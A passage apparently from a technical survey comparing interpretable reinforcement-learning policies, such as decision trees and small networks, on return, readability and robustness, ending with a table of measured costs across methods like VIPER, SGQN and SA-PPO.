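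Policies can rank differently by size than by the time they take to choose an action. A full tree of depth six has 63 splits, but choosing an action takes only six comparisons. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and four outputs needs 448 multiplications for every action. Trees were easier to interpret than networks when measured by time, as earlier user studies had found, but a compact network could score better than a tree when measured by size.

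No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. The copies almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks but did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games. No small policy solved Seaquest, whose observations have 180 numbers. The copies also did better when they, rather than their teachers, chose the actions during training, so part of the loss on harder tasks is probably copying error.

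Kohler and colleagues overstate their result when they say that Pong requires a minimum level of interpretability. Their threshold for solving the game is no higher than the score of the teacher, a large neural network, so the result shows only that their small networks copied the teacher badly. Their measures also don't account for what the inputs mean, and the study had no human participants.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that its oblique trees match their deep teachers and that people can edit them. This is compatible with the results of the larger benchmark, because oblique splits can compare inputs with each other. The evidence suggests that readable policies often perform as well as less readable ones on tasks with a few meaningful inputs, but tend to fall further behind as the number of inputs grows.

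### The measured costs side by side

The rows of the table below differ in task, baseline and amount of tuning, so a smaller loss in one row doesn't mean that its method is better. Blank cells mark gaps in the evidence.

| Method | Change in return | Robustness evidence | Extra training cost | Cost of an explanation | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty on $\log\pi$ | −9% to −44%, depending on $\lambda$ | Classifiers only: good against most transferred attacks, poor against direct ones | Time per batch about doubled (classifiers) | One backward pass | Walking humanoids |
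| DIGR | About none, judging by training curves | Four gradient-based attacks | A teacher, a second training run and stored maps | 0.0021 seconds | Grid world, Breakout, highway driving |
| SGQN | 543 to 938 in training, against SAC | 125 to 748 on hard backgrounds | 5 hours to 15 | Almost none | Five control tasks, two robot-arm tasks |
| Attention layer with coarse maps | −5% to +142% | | | Almost none | Six Atari games |
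| Concept bottleneck (LICORICE) | 0% to −1%, against PPO with true concepts | | 300 to 5,000 labelled observations | Almost none | Cart-pole, two grid worlds, two Atari games |
| Tree trained directly (SYMPOL) | None on CartPole, 241 to −57 on LunarLander | | | Reading one path | Simple control, grid worlds |
| Tree copied from a network (VIPER) | None on Pong, −4% on half-cheetah, with very large trees | Proof that one tree never loses a simplified Pong | A teacher and repeated fitting | Reading one path | Cart-pole, Pong, half-cheetah |
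| Connection cost | −1% to −13% | | 17% more time | None once someone has identified the modules | Three small grid worlds |
| Adversarial regulariser (SA-PPO, SA-DQN) | −49% on half-cheetah, +26% on a humanoid | Six kinds of attack, including a learned adversary | 35 hours in total for SA-DQN | | Atari games, simulated robots |
| More training levels | 63% to 99% of unseen levels completed | | | | CoinRun |
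| Prover-verifier training | About half the gain in accuracy of training on correctness alone | | A new verifier every round | Reading the solution | Grade-school maths |
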